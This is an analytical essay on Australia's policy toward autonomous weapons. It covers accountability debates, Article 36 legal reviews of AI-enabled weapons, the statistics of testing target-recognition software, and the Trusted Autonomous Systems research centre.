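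The Canberra Working Group's principles, published by E-International Relations, contain a reply to the dignity argument. On this view, nobody can delegate a moral choice to a weapon, because a weapon is not a moral agent and only functions as people programmed it. This counters the claim that responsibility passes to the machine, but it is a much weaker reply to the objection that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a pattern. A critic can agree that the machine chose nothing and still hold that objection.

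Campaigners also make a more practical argument for a treaty. In the version Caldwell quotes, Australia's 2019 conclusion depends on states meeting their legal obligations and having "a thorough internal process". Australia can promise this only for itself, and a large part of a treaty's purpose would be to control other countries' weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) therefore considers voluntary measures insufficient, including the 2023 American political declaration that Australia supports.

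In August 2021, Defence answered a question from the member of parliament Josh Wilson about its position on autonomous weapons. *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (McNabb, 2021) reports that the reply largely repeated Australia's 2018 position that a ban or a new legal framework would be premature and that the weapons might save lives. Saving lives would be a good reason to reject a total ban, but it is a weaker reason to reject the ICRC's limits, which would still allow a ship to defend itself against missiles. The ICRC also disputes that new rules would be premature, because states restricted exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 before either could cause widespread suffering.

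### Does it only describe what armies already do?

Sanders gives the fullest assessment of the system of control and favours it on balance. Different legal questions arise at different points in a weapon's life, and the system lets people answer each one at that point. Sanders finds this more nuanced than looking for compliance at "a single 'touch' point", and thinks it could also accommodate social and ethical decisions about what to delegate. The system fits the six-step process the Australian Defence Force already uses to apply the law to targeting.

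Sanders also writes that the approach is "nothing novel", since it reframes the way a modern military already buys weapons and uses force. This familiarity is one of two strengths that Sanders thinks can also be weaknesses. The people who must carry out the system already understand it, and complying takes few resources. But a military can then adopt it superficially. If nobody gives the system specific resources, or examines how it works as a whole for the particular problems of autonomy, Sanders expects it to be "prone to failure".

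In Australia's defence, the guiding question for the March 2019 session called for a description, and the one Australia gave was informative to the many delegates who had never worked in a targeting headquarters. But it is harder to use that description to support the conclusion that existing law is enough. The procedures were developed for weapons whose users generally chose the target. Their record with those weapons is evidence that they work when a person makes the last judgment, but it can't show that they work equally well when no person does.

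### No agreed point of failure

Anyone using the nine stages to judge a weapon needs a number or a rule for deciding what is acceptable. In the example, testers found that the munition's software mistakes 1 in 500 civilian machines for a launcher. Australia's scheme requires somebody to test this and somebody to review the result, but it does not specify whether an error rate of 1 in 500, or even 1 in 50, is acceptable.

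According to Sanders, Australia still has to specify the standards the machine must meet and how the assurance processes at different stages interact. It must also decide which legal judgments a machine may carry out from criteria set in advance, and which depend so much on context that a person has to make them in real time. Sanders calls setting the standards a policy decision, because it means deciding how much legal risk a state will accept. Lawyers have hardly explored that question even for ordinary weapons.

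Official assurances have been too vague to fill the gap. Caldwell quotes Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, promising in 2017 that there would "always be human interaction with autonomous systems". Switching a weapon on and walking away counts as interaction, so it is hard to think of a weapon that the promise would rule out. When Sanders wrote in 2024, Australia had not yet published its principles for military AI. The Australian Department of Defence has since committed to lawfulness, values-based principles and "proportionate controls", but somebody must still decide what is proportionate for each weapon.

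Supporters of Australia's approach can reply that no single threshold would suit every weapon, and that rival proposals have the same problem. There is no agreed amount of control that counts as "meaningful", and "sufficiently" in the ICRC's first prohibition also needs interpreting. This is fair, but a ban on targeting people is fairly easy to apply, and so is SafeGround's proposed ban on weapons when nobody can limit where or for how long they operate. Civilian practice also weakens the claim that variety rules out standards. The ICRC's 2019 paper notes that industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars all have stringent industry standards for supervision, deactivation, reliability and operating limits. These machines have little in common, so they have separate standards.

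The same paper distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Any threshold for weapons would need this distinction. The munition's 1 in 500 figure measures reliability in open country. A threshold based on that figure alone would pass a weapon that fails rarely but in ways nobody can foresee, and a commander could not plan around those failures.

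### Who would answer for a mistake

The second strength Sanders identifies is that legal assessment throughout a weapon's life can cover everything that affects how the weapon behaves. The matching weakness is "diffusion of accountability". When many people each hold a small part of the responsibility, each may assume that legal compliance is somebody else's job. Sanders says this criticism could apply to any modern military process built as a system, but considers the problem particularly acute where people also tend to trust machines too much.

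Caldwell makes the legal version of the objection. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known of it, and a person who deploys a robot is directly liable for its acts only if they intended a crime. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians through an error nobody intended or expected, perhaps no one has committed an offence.

The blame can also fall almost entirely on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which the public blamed an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

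Elish's main case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off cooling water. The reactor shut down and the backup cooling started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let water drain away, and other valves that workers had left closed after a routine test two days earlier blocked the backup supply. No indicator in the control room showed that these valves were closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error, though plant managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running.

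The munition's operator is in a similar position. If the munition hits an excavator, the log will record that the operator had 15 seconds to cancel and did not. "Operator error" would then be the easiest finding, even though the designers set the 15-second limit years earlier and the testers left that model of excavator out of their tests. A nine-stage system makes that finding more likely if it keeps poor records of the early stages and an excellent log of the final screen.

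Both worries have decent replies. At the March 2019 session, according to Digital Watch, Japan held that violations should be attributed to states or individuals just as they are with conventional weapons, so a state can be answerable even when no individual has committed a crime. The Canberra Working Group holds people responsible for a weapon's intended effects and for unintended effects they could have foreseen. It also expects one authorising officer to sign out each autonomous aircraft and to be responsible for ensuring that every check has taken place, which prevents everyone from blaming someone else.

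However, the officer who signs does not necessarily deserve the blame. Devitt sets three conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances, and the ability to act on the decision. A commander who received only part of the relevant information does not meet the knowledge condition. Similarly, an officer can sign to confirm that a test took place without knowing that it left out a common excavator. Assigning blame fairly would therefore require records from every stage that show who signed, what each person knew, and what each could have changed.

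### What early decisions cannot foresee

Early decisions about proportionality are the most likely to go out of date because, as Sanders points out, the military value of a strike changes with the situation, time and place.

Suppose the launcher in the valley threatens six transport aircraft due to pass at 6:30. At 6:00 the commander judges that the risk to one farm worker near the launcher is not excessive, and orders the search. At 6:08 the aircraft turn back because of bad weather. The launcher no longer threatens anything that morning, so the advantage of destroying it is much smaller and the same risk to the farm worker may have become excessive. Better target recognition would not help, because nothing in front of the munition's camera has changed and the relevant information is at an airbase hundreds of kilometres away.

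One remedy is to keep a person in contact with the weapon so that headquarters can call off the attack. Another is to shorten the time between decision and attack. The Canberra group's rule is that a greater risk of harm requires more immediate authorisation from command, and that a weapon should operate alone only for as long as its users can reasonably foresee the risk.

Sanders proposes a control that keeps the weapon out of strikes where it cannot adequately assess proportionality. Planners could choose places where the proportionality judgment would stay the same whatever happened to the military advantage. If no civilians are within several kilometres of the launcher, the expected harm is close to zero and the attack remains proportionate even after the aircraft turn back. This is a good solution, and it brings Australia's approach close to the ICRC's limit on situations of use. Its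 drawback is that early decisions can then replace later ones in deserts and at sea but rarely in towns.

Devitt's advance control directive is a broader defence of early decisions, modelled on patients' advance care directives. Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind. But care directives also fail because circumstances change, and restricting a weapon's functions does not prevent changes in the weather or in the behaviour of the enemy and people living nearby. The reply is strongest for Devitt's less controversial examples, such as a torpedo sent to disable a ship.

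### Are many checks safer than one?

Sanders concludes that the approach's success depends on how rigorously Australia sets each standard and whether it understands how the risks accepted at each stage add up. The intuitive case for nine stages is that a fault has to get past all of them, and simple arithmetic can show when this is true.

Suppose that each check misses 10 per cent of faults. If three checks are independent, only 0.1 per cent of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if all three rely on the same flawed test data, they may miss exactly the same faults. In that case, 10 per cent still get through, and the second and third checks add paperwork and confidence without improving safety.

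Most real systems fall between fully independent checks and checks that all miss the same faults. Let *c* be the share of faults that no check can detect because all the checks rely on the same evidence, and *q* the share of the remaining faults that each check misses independently. If each check misses 10 per cent of faults overall, then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.1. The share of faults that gets past all *n* checks is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*.

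| Faults hidden from every check, per 1,000 | Missed by one check | Missed by three checks | Missed by nine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | Almost none |
| 10 | 100 | About 11 | About 10 |
| 50 | 100 | About 50 | About 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even a small blind spot shared by every check can account for most of the faults they miss. If 10 faults in 1,000 are hidden from every check, three checks miss about 11 times as many faults as three independent checks would, and adding six more barely helps.

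For faults in target recognition, Australia's nine stages are closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. The testers left out the excavator model, so the error rate in their report, 1 in 500, is too low. The people at the later stages all do their jobs, but none of them looks at an excavator. Legal reviewers rely on the test report, since Sanders describes them as deciding from test data and information that the developers provide. The officer who accepts the weapon takes responsibility for its known faults, and this one is unknown. The planners use the 1 in 500 figure in their estimate, which the commander then reads.

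Other faults meet few checks. Only crew certification, for example, is likely to catch a badly trained operator. Because the nine stages mostly examine different things, multiplying nine small probabilities together would not give the overall risk. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, but a single testing mistake still blocked its backup water.

Defence could make the stages more independent. A second team could collect its own test images in places the developers did not choose, and legal reviewers could order their own trials. The rehearsal before deployment already helps if the crews use local machinery. All of this takes time and money, which reduces the low-cost advantage that Sanders counts as a strength.

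The operator is potentially the most independent check, because the live video shows the actual machine that morning. That independence is a better argument for human judgment close to the attack than any claim that people are more accurate than software. If the earlier stages all miss the same kind of fault and let 100 faults in 1,000 through, an operator who misses 30 per cent of them, independently of the software, still cuts the total to 30.

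That benefit depends on the operator forming a separate opinion. The ICRC's 2019 paper cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as one reason why supervision doesn't solve every problem. Devitt describes a ground robot that is 95 per cent confident it has found an enemy truck, when fog is making it classify every vehicle as a truck. The score measures how well the image fits the model, and the model came from the same training data as every other number in the chain. An operator who has 15 seconds and a screen showing 97 per cent may trust the score, in which case the total stays at 100.

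## How Australia reviews the legality of new weapons

Australia's claim that existing law is enough depends heavily on the legal review at stage three, because a lawyer can keep a weapon out of service altogether at that stage.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, the only other treaty that mentions such reviews is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets.

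*New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on the legal and engineering problems of weapons reviews, gives examples of the different ways the law prohibits weapons. A treaty bans biological weapons outright. Lasers are generally lawful unless they are designed to blind people permanently. Incendiary weapons are lawful, but aircraft may not drop them on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. Most of the work of reviewing an autonomous weapon is identifying the circumstances in which its use would be unlawful.

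The reviewer must also decide whether something needs a review. Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, including any sensor or software integral to it. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or sending armed drones in swarms. Under these definitions, some software needs a review even though it never fires anything. Israel's Lavender system marked suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as possible targets, and intelligence officers then made the final decisions. Buchan considers Lavender a means of warfare because it informed those decisions, but would not count software that only helps a ship navigate.

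Colonel Damian Copeland, a legal officer who directed operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force (ADF), has done much of the Australian work on reviewing autonomous weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), published by a law of war institute at the American military academy at West Point, Copeland describes the traditional review in four steps:

1. Decide whether the item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare.
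2. Check whether a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts it.
3. If none does, apply the general prohibitions on superfluous injury, unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects.
4. Add any limits from national policy.

No treaty specifically bans swords, for example, so a review of a new sword would depend on the third step. A review of an autonomous weapon would also depend on the third step, unless the weapon carries a prohibited munition, because states have not yet agreed on a treaty on autonomy.

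These steps establish whether a weapon can be lawful in its normal or expected use. The commander and the user remain responsible for distinction, proportionality and precautions in a particular attack. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the example of a heavy machine gun. The reviewer checks its ammunition and effects but does not assess whether a surrendering soldier will be spared, because the gunner is responsible for that.

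### The Australian procedure

A SIPRI compendium (2017) described the review procedures of nine countries, but not Australia's. In 2018 Australia submitted a working paper, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process* (CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.6), to the Geneva talks. Defence's instructions and legal guide describe how the department carries out the process.

The people responsible for a weapon have to submit it for legal review. The Australian Department of Defence's *AG7* (2020), an instruction on legal services, required a review of new or materially modified weapons before they entered service. Staff had to involve Defence Legal from the time they first studied a weapon. Contractors had the same duty only if their contract said so. AG7 replaced an earlier instruction devoted to weapons reviews, and its stated period of effect ended on 25 July 2023.

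The Australian Department of Defence released AG7 under freedom of information law, together with review criteria and a list of 18 treaties for reviewers to consider. The treaties run from the St Petersburg Declaration to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and include agreements on outer space, nuclear tests and environmental modification, while a final entry covers every other rule that binds Australia. The criteria refer to superfluous injury, indiscriminate effects and damage to the natural environment. They also cite the Protocol's articles on proportionality and the choice of weapons, which, according to Copeland, a traditional review does not normally cover. For an ordinary bomb, reviewing proportionality probably means asking whether a commander could ever use it proportionately, rather than whether a given attack would be proportionate.

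Legal officers conduct the reviews but need evidence from others. The evidence Buchan lists includes test results, computer modelling, laboratory studies, health assessments, ballistics and the technical specification. Article 36 requires reviewers to understand the weapon well enough to tell whether the evidence supports the finding, though they need not be engineers or doctors. This requirement is fairly demanding for software.

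According to Sanders and Copeland, a reviewer can advise that using a conventional weapon in armed conflict is unlawful, lawful, or lawful with restrictions. The hypothetical loitering munition fell into the last category because the reviewers approved it only for open country.

The ADF revised its guide to these reviews in 2024. According to Copeland, Part I gives definitions and individual responsibilities, Part II explains the traditional steps to legal officers, and a new Part III adds analysis for autonomous weapons and other emerging technology. The guide is public (Buchan cites a copy dated 10 April 2024), but outsiders usually cannot see the reviews of particular weapons, because states often classify them or otherwise keep them confidential.

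### What changes when a weapon selects its target

If the heavy machine gun defends a position by itself, no gunner decides whether to spare someone who surrenders. Sanders and Copeland argue that the reviewer must then examine in detail the rules that a traditional review leaves to the gunner, including the duties to protect a person who is out of the fight and to take precautions. Copeland's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, concludes for the same reason that the traditional review is insufficient for these weapons.

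The thesis proposes an additional step, the "functional review", which examines only those functions of the weapon that the targeting rules govern. For the loitering munition, that would mean its search, recognition, attack and abort functions, but not its wings or its battery, except where they affect the others. Copeland has since developed the proposal in a 2025 book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The functional review has eight elements, which would apply to the munition like this:

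| Element of the functional review | Question about the invented munition |
|---|---|
| Relevant rules | Which duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution do its functions affect? |
| Standard of compliance | How many false matches are acceptable? |
| Operational context | Does the approval cover smoke, harvest time or the edge of a town? |
| Technical and performance data | Which machines did the testers fly it past, and how often did it mistake them? |
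| Legal risk | What harm could a false match cause in each setting? |
| Human control | Can an operator really cancel within 15 seconds? |
| Human responsibility | Who orders the search, and who may change the abort rules? |
| Reliability, predictability and explainability | Can the developers say why it matched a vehicle? |

The second row is the hardest to complete. Sanders and Copeland point to the *Galić* case, in which an international criminal tribunal asked whether an attacker had a "reasonable belief" that the target was lawful. They suggest that a state might hold a machine to a higher standard. But reasonable belief depends on what a person could conclude from the information they had, while an error rate measures how often a system is wrong. A soldier in fog may reasonably mistake a tractor for a military vehicle, and a court could excuse it. If testing shows that software makes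 the same mistake in 1 of every 50 cases in fog, the state knows this before it launches the weapon. Somebody has to decide whether launching it anyway would be reasonable, because test results can't settle that question.

Sanders and Copeland also propose a matrix for recording performance. Each line would cover one legal task, such as telling a civilian object from a particular military target, and record how well the weapon performs it at different distances and in different light, terrain and weather. Engineers could use the matrix as a specification, testers could fill it in, and reviewers could restrict the weapon's use wherever its performance fell short.

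They give the example of an aerial weapon that can recognise a target to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer would restrict its use accordingly, and the weapon would need a control to enforce the restriction. A munition diving at 50 metres a second covers 30 metres in 0.6 seconds. The cancel command in the earlier example stops working 3 seconds before impact, when the munition is 150 metres away, so the software would confirm the target only after the operator could no longer intervene. In practice, such a restriction would rule out attacks through smoke.

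Copeland and Reynolds (2017), in *How to Avoid 'Summoning the Demon'*, had earlier considered how to collect the evidence. As Sanders and Copeland describe this approach, reviewers would examine the code first, then run virtual tests and finally physical ones, checking each legal task at every level. Developers would learn early which tasks the weapon could not perform, and could then improve the software or program the weapon to refer that decision to a person.

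The functional review depends heavily on its test data, and Buchan gives four reasons why the data may mislead. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a result, so good test results may be due more to luck than to sound recognition. Developers may also have trained the network on incomplete or biased images. A system that continues to learn can behave in ways that no test covered. Finally, an enemy can interfere with the software or change how objects look, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport. Buchan places the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it if no limit is adequate.

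### What 300 trials without an error prove

If testers fly the loitering munition past civilian machines 300 times and it never mistakes one for a launcher, its true error rate could still be almost 1 per cent.

If the true error rate is *e* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Software with an error rate of 1 per cent would therefore have a 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Because that chance is below 5 per cent, statisticians say after 300 clean trials, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. At the same confidence level, *n* clean trials support an upper limit of about 3/*n*.

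Somewhat lower error rates remain quite plausible. Software that makes 1 error in 200 trials would complete 300 trials without an error about 22 per cent of the time. The testers would need about 1,500 error-free trials to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 500, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the munition's figure of 1 in 500 came from 3 errors in 1,500 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 190.

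An error rate of 1 per cent would raise the chance of a false match in the valley from just under 0.5 per cent to 2.4 per cent. In a search of the full 50 square kilometres that the reviewers approved, the chance of at least one false match would be nearly 10 per cent, even though the weapon made no errors in 300 trials.

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent. If the testers photograph 10 excavators 30 times each, and the software treats every picture of the same excavator alike, they have run only 10 trials. Ten trials without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26 per cent, and more photographs of the same excavators would not lower that limit.

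The figures also apply only to conditions like those in the tests. If all 300 flights took place over open country on clear days, the limit does not cover the edge of a town or a valley full of smoke. If the matrix has 10 combinations of light, weather and terrain, and the testers divide 300 trials equally among them, each combination gets 30. With no errors, the upper limit for each is about 9.5 per cent. To get the original 1 per cent limit for every combination, the testers need about 3,000 trials in total.

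A bullet's accuracy is much easier to measure than the reliability of recognition software. Testers on a firing range can measure how far each shot lands from the point of aim, so even a hit helps them estimate how widely the shots spread. About 30 shots are usually enough to estimate that spread to within a third. The testers can then use well-understood physics to calculate how often the rifle will hit at other distances and in other winds. A recognition test shows only whether the software was right, and there is no comparable physics for predicting how it will classify an excavator it has never seen. An enemy can also study the software and try to deceive it, whereas a bullet's path doesn't depend on what the target looks like.

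*New capabilities in warfare* cites a 2008 American defence report which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable with real data. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, but the finding is still a good reason for a legal reviewer to ask where the test images came from before looking at the test score.

Reviewers cannot wait for enough trials to cover every possible battlefield. Simulations help, if testers have checked that they resemble the real world. Giving the weapon a narrow task also helps, because it takes far fewer trials to show that a munition can recognise one kind of launcher in one kind of landscape. These statistical limits support approving a weapon only for the conditions in which it was tested, and they are a strong argument against approving it with a general statement that it "can distinguish" military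 targets from civilian ones.

### When to review again

The legal finding applies to the weapon as tested. Copeland proposes extending the review across the weapon's life in three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers explain the law to the designers before the design is final. In the determinative stage, which includes the traditional review, the state decides whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in conflict. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful during use.

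At the informative stage, a lawyer could have questioned the cancel command's 15 seconds while the munition was still being designed. The governance stage addresses another weakness in the nine stages, which is that limits can be lost after stage three. Copeland said in March 2024 that the ADF would trial the functional review over the next 12 to 24 months, so the trial was due to end by March 2026.

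Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2022), in *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*, also favour reviews throughout a weapon's life. Rain Liivoja, a law professor, has worked with Copeland and Sanders on several of the Australian projects. Buchan disagrees with them, and with the ADF's 2024 guide, about what Article 36 requires, arguing that it covers "new" weapons and that an existing weapon becomes new only when someone makes a material change to it. Giving an AI-enabled drone a lighter airframe to save fuel would not be a material change. Cyber defence software would need another review if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into their own networks.

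Buchan's reading fits the text better, since "new" would mean very little if it covered every weapon in service. The practical difference is still smaller than it looks. An engineer can usually tell from an aircraft's drawings whether a change is material, but nobody can tell whether retraining has materially changed a recogniser without testing it. A state that wants to review only material changes would therefore still have to monitor all of them. Australia can do this as policy even if Article 36 does not require it.

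Sanders and Copeland suggest that the level of review should depend on the change to the weapon. A legal officer in the field could assess a small operational change by building on the original review, while adding machine learning might require analysis at the strategic level of government. This is sensible if someone defines "small" in advance, because the officer in the field has the least time and engineering support.

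At a symposium in May 2025, participants imagined an enemy who puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The weapons would then need a software update, perhaps within hours. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough argue that the army's central review office could not keep up with a series of such changes. They propose letting lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, delegating some approvals to commanders and their legal staff in the theatre of operations, and setting up a faster board for urgent cases. They also ask the army to define when retraining a previously reviewed weapon requires a new review.

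Delegation would shorten the wait for a lawyer, but the lawyer would still need evidence. If each test flight takes 20 minutes, 300 flights would take one aircraft 100 hours. A unit could instead run the updated software on a stored set of images in about an hour. That would show whether the software now performed worse on vehicles already in the set. It would reveal much less about tanks with tyres on them, of which the unit may have only a few pictures, or about civilian vehicles that look like them. A quick approval could reasonably cover the conditions in the stored images and keep a person in control in all others.

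Software that learns during an operation makes the timing even harder. A state has to decide whether a new behaviour is lawful before the weapon uses it, so a monthly review would come too late for anything the software learned in the first week. The reviewer would have to set limits in advance on everything the software might learn before the next review. For the ADF's notional learning aircraft, a limit might stop it from accepting a lower match score or attacking closer to people. If many aircraft learned separately, each would also become a slightly different weapon. It would be simpler to send their data back to the developers, retrain the software once and issue one tested version to all of them.

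A change in use can require a new review even if the software stays the same. The ICRC reported in March 2026 that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also saw a trend towards loosening limits on where forces use them and on which targets. A review that approved a weapon for the open sea does not support using it near a port. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again if its legal obligations change, so a new treaty on autonomous weapons would require Australia to review its existing weapons again.

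### Weapons that come without their test data

Suppose Australia had bought the loitering munition from a foreign company whose sales brochure gives its error rate as 1 in 500. The Australian reviewer does not know which machines the company tested, how many flights it made or whether any were near a town, and so can do little with the figure. The company may regard the training images as a trade secret, and its government may classify the test results. *New capabilities in warfare* observes that weapons data is often highly classified and divided among people with separate permissions, so lawyers, engineers and operators have to work together to get around the restrictions.

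Defence can best solve this problem before the purchase, by making the test records a condition of the sale. Contractors' duties under AG7 depended on their contracts, so an omission could leave the reviewer with no right to ask for the records. Some AI projects may also have a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which contractors are asked to write under the 2021 method for ethical AI in Defence. The plan can supply information for the review. If the seller will not provide the data, Defence can run its own trials, which would need 1,500 clean flights to support the brochure's claim, or it can severely restrict the weapon's use.

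Australia can't simply rely on an ally's review. According to McKee and Colclough, American lawyers check whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or falls into a prohibited category, and may then recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement. But the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, or the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that are on Australia's list of treaties, so a weapon could be lawful for American forces but unlawful for Australian ones. Allied test data is still very valuable, and sharing it will matter for any autonomous weapons that come out of AUKUS, Australia's defence partnership with the United States and Britain.

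### The expert meetings

Since 2023 Australia has brought together government lawyers and outside experts to compare how they review autonomous weapons. The ADF held the first meeting in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the preparation in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). The organisers went through the written submissions to the Geneva talks from 2013 to 2023 and found that positions on legal reviews had hardly developed. They drew 18 discussion points from them, which participants at the meeting expanded into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

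The participants also identified six challenges, including what counts as a modification that needs another review, what a reviewer has to know about the place where the weapon will operate, and where legal review ends and lawyers' advice to commanders during operations begins. This last boundary is clear for a rifle, because the reviewer assesses the weapon and the adviser the attack. With the loitering munition, both have to consider whether its software will work in a particular valley, and each might assume the other has checked.

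Copeland chaired the second meeting, held in Sydney from 16 to 18 April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the first day, the governments explained their national practices. The participants then discussed common definitions, the role of industry, the security of the weapons and how much states should disclose. Australia took a working paper on the meetings (listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.9) to Geneva in August 2024.

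Australia held the third meeting in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025 with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), governments again presented their practices, and participants heard how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting national reviews. The meetings have produced a shared list of problems and a draft list of good practices. Neither is binding, and a state that follows a good practice, such as involving engineers early, must still decide for itself what error rate to accept.

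### Secret reviews by a few states

Critics object that legal reviews are a poor safeguard because most states do not appear to conduct them. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The true number may be higher, since the estimate is old and counts only known reviewers, but five years later Wolf and colleagues, who want reviews to succeed, described the practice as "far from universal". The United States and Israel conduct reviews although they are not parties to the Protocol, but the United States denies that customary law requires them.

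The secrecy makes it hard to tell how good the existing reviews are. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, told the Geneva talks that few states had been willing to discuss their procedures at the previous year's meeting, and that too few seemed to conduct comprehensive reviews. Each state also interprets the law for itself when it reviews a weapon, and the lawyers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. Sanders and Cavdarski found that reviewers' independence was one of the six main themes in states' submissions, so governments recognise the problem too.

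Cost is another obstacle. In May 2023, Sri Lanka's Permanent Mission (2023) supported legal reviews but warned that reviewing autonomous weapons would require technical, medical, legal and operational experts, and that the reviews would have to be repeated often. The 300-trial example supports this concern. A small state that buys a few dozen munitions is unlikely to fly thousands of tests, and would depend largely on the information the seller chose to provide.

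The advocacy group Article 36 (2016) reported that civil society organisations and a few states doubted that improving national reviews was the best way to address autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* observes that legal reviews have taken up a substantial part of the Group of Governmental Experts' work. This leaves the group less time to negotiate limits.

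Supporters reply that states need reviews whether or not the Geneva talks produce a treaty. If states agree to prohibit some autonomous weapons, as Sanders and Cavdarski point out, each government will need someone to determine whether a particular weapon is prohibited, and that is a legal review. If they agree on nothing, they still need reviews to check weapons against existing law. This is a convincing argument for doing reviews well, but not an argument against a treaty. A clear prohibition would give reviewers something definite to apply, so there is less reason to treat reviews and a treaty as alternatives.

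Supporters also answer the complaint about secrecy by sharing their methods. The UK government (2016) published an account of its process and held a forum in 2015 for states to compare practices. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* reports that participants at the first Sydney meeting considered transparency and information-sharing central to getting more states to conduct reviews. Publishing the ADF guide was a step toward that goal, because a state with no review procedure can copy the one in the guide.

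Some secrecy is also justified. If Australia published the finding on the loitering munition, an enemy would learn that it aborts within 80 metres of a person and may not operate in towns, and could protect its launchers by placing them in towns or near people. Australia could publish the general standards it applies, such as how it decides how many trials are enough, without revealing the limits of any one weapon.

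The meetings have been less useful for building confidence between rivals. Wolf and colleagues describe the community around the meetings as one of "like-minded States", and the eight governments at the 2024 meeting included neither Russia nor China. Knowing that Norway reviews its weapons carefully gives Australia little protection against a country that does not. Other governments also could not learn from Australia's guide whether a particular Australian weapon had passed review on the basis of 300 trials or 30,000.

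## The Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre

Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) funded an A$9 million research programme on the ethics and law of military robots while also paying companies to develop them. Rain Liivoja, one of the lawyers who favour reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their lives, co-led the programme.

### Who pays, who leads and who owns the results

Australia has funded Cooperative Research Centres since 1990 to get companies and universities working on the same problems. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program* describes the military version. Defence chooses the research field. A chair recruits the founding members and writes a plan, and the minister decides whether to fund it. The centre then becomes a company limited by guarantee, a common form for Australian non-profits, and its board selects the projects.

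A company must lead every project, with universities and public research agencies contributing. That company generally owns the resulting intellectual property. Defence gets a royalty-free licence to use it for research, so it would presumably have to buy the finished product for its forces. This arrangement gives companies a good reason to join, but it also means the centre mostly funds work that a company hopes to sell.

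TAS was the first Defence Cooperative Research Centre. According to the Minister for Defence Industry's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017), its founding members were BAE Systems Australia, the smaller company DefendTex, RMIT University and Defence. ADBR, a defence trade magazine, reported that TAS was formally launched at a robotics conference in Brisbane on 22 May 2018.

The federal government promised A$50 million over seven years, and Queensland, where TAS has its headquarters, matched this with A$50 million in cash and in-kind support. The Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020) lists the federal grant as A$55 million, corrected from A$50 million. The extra 10 per cent matches the rate of Australia's goods and services tax, so the higher figure is probably the same grant with tax added.

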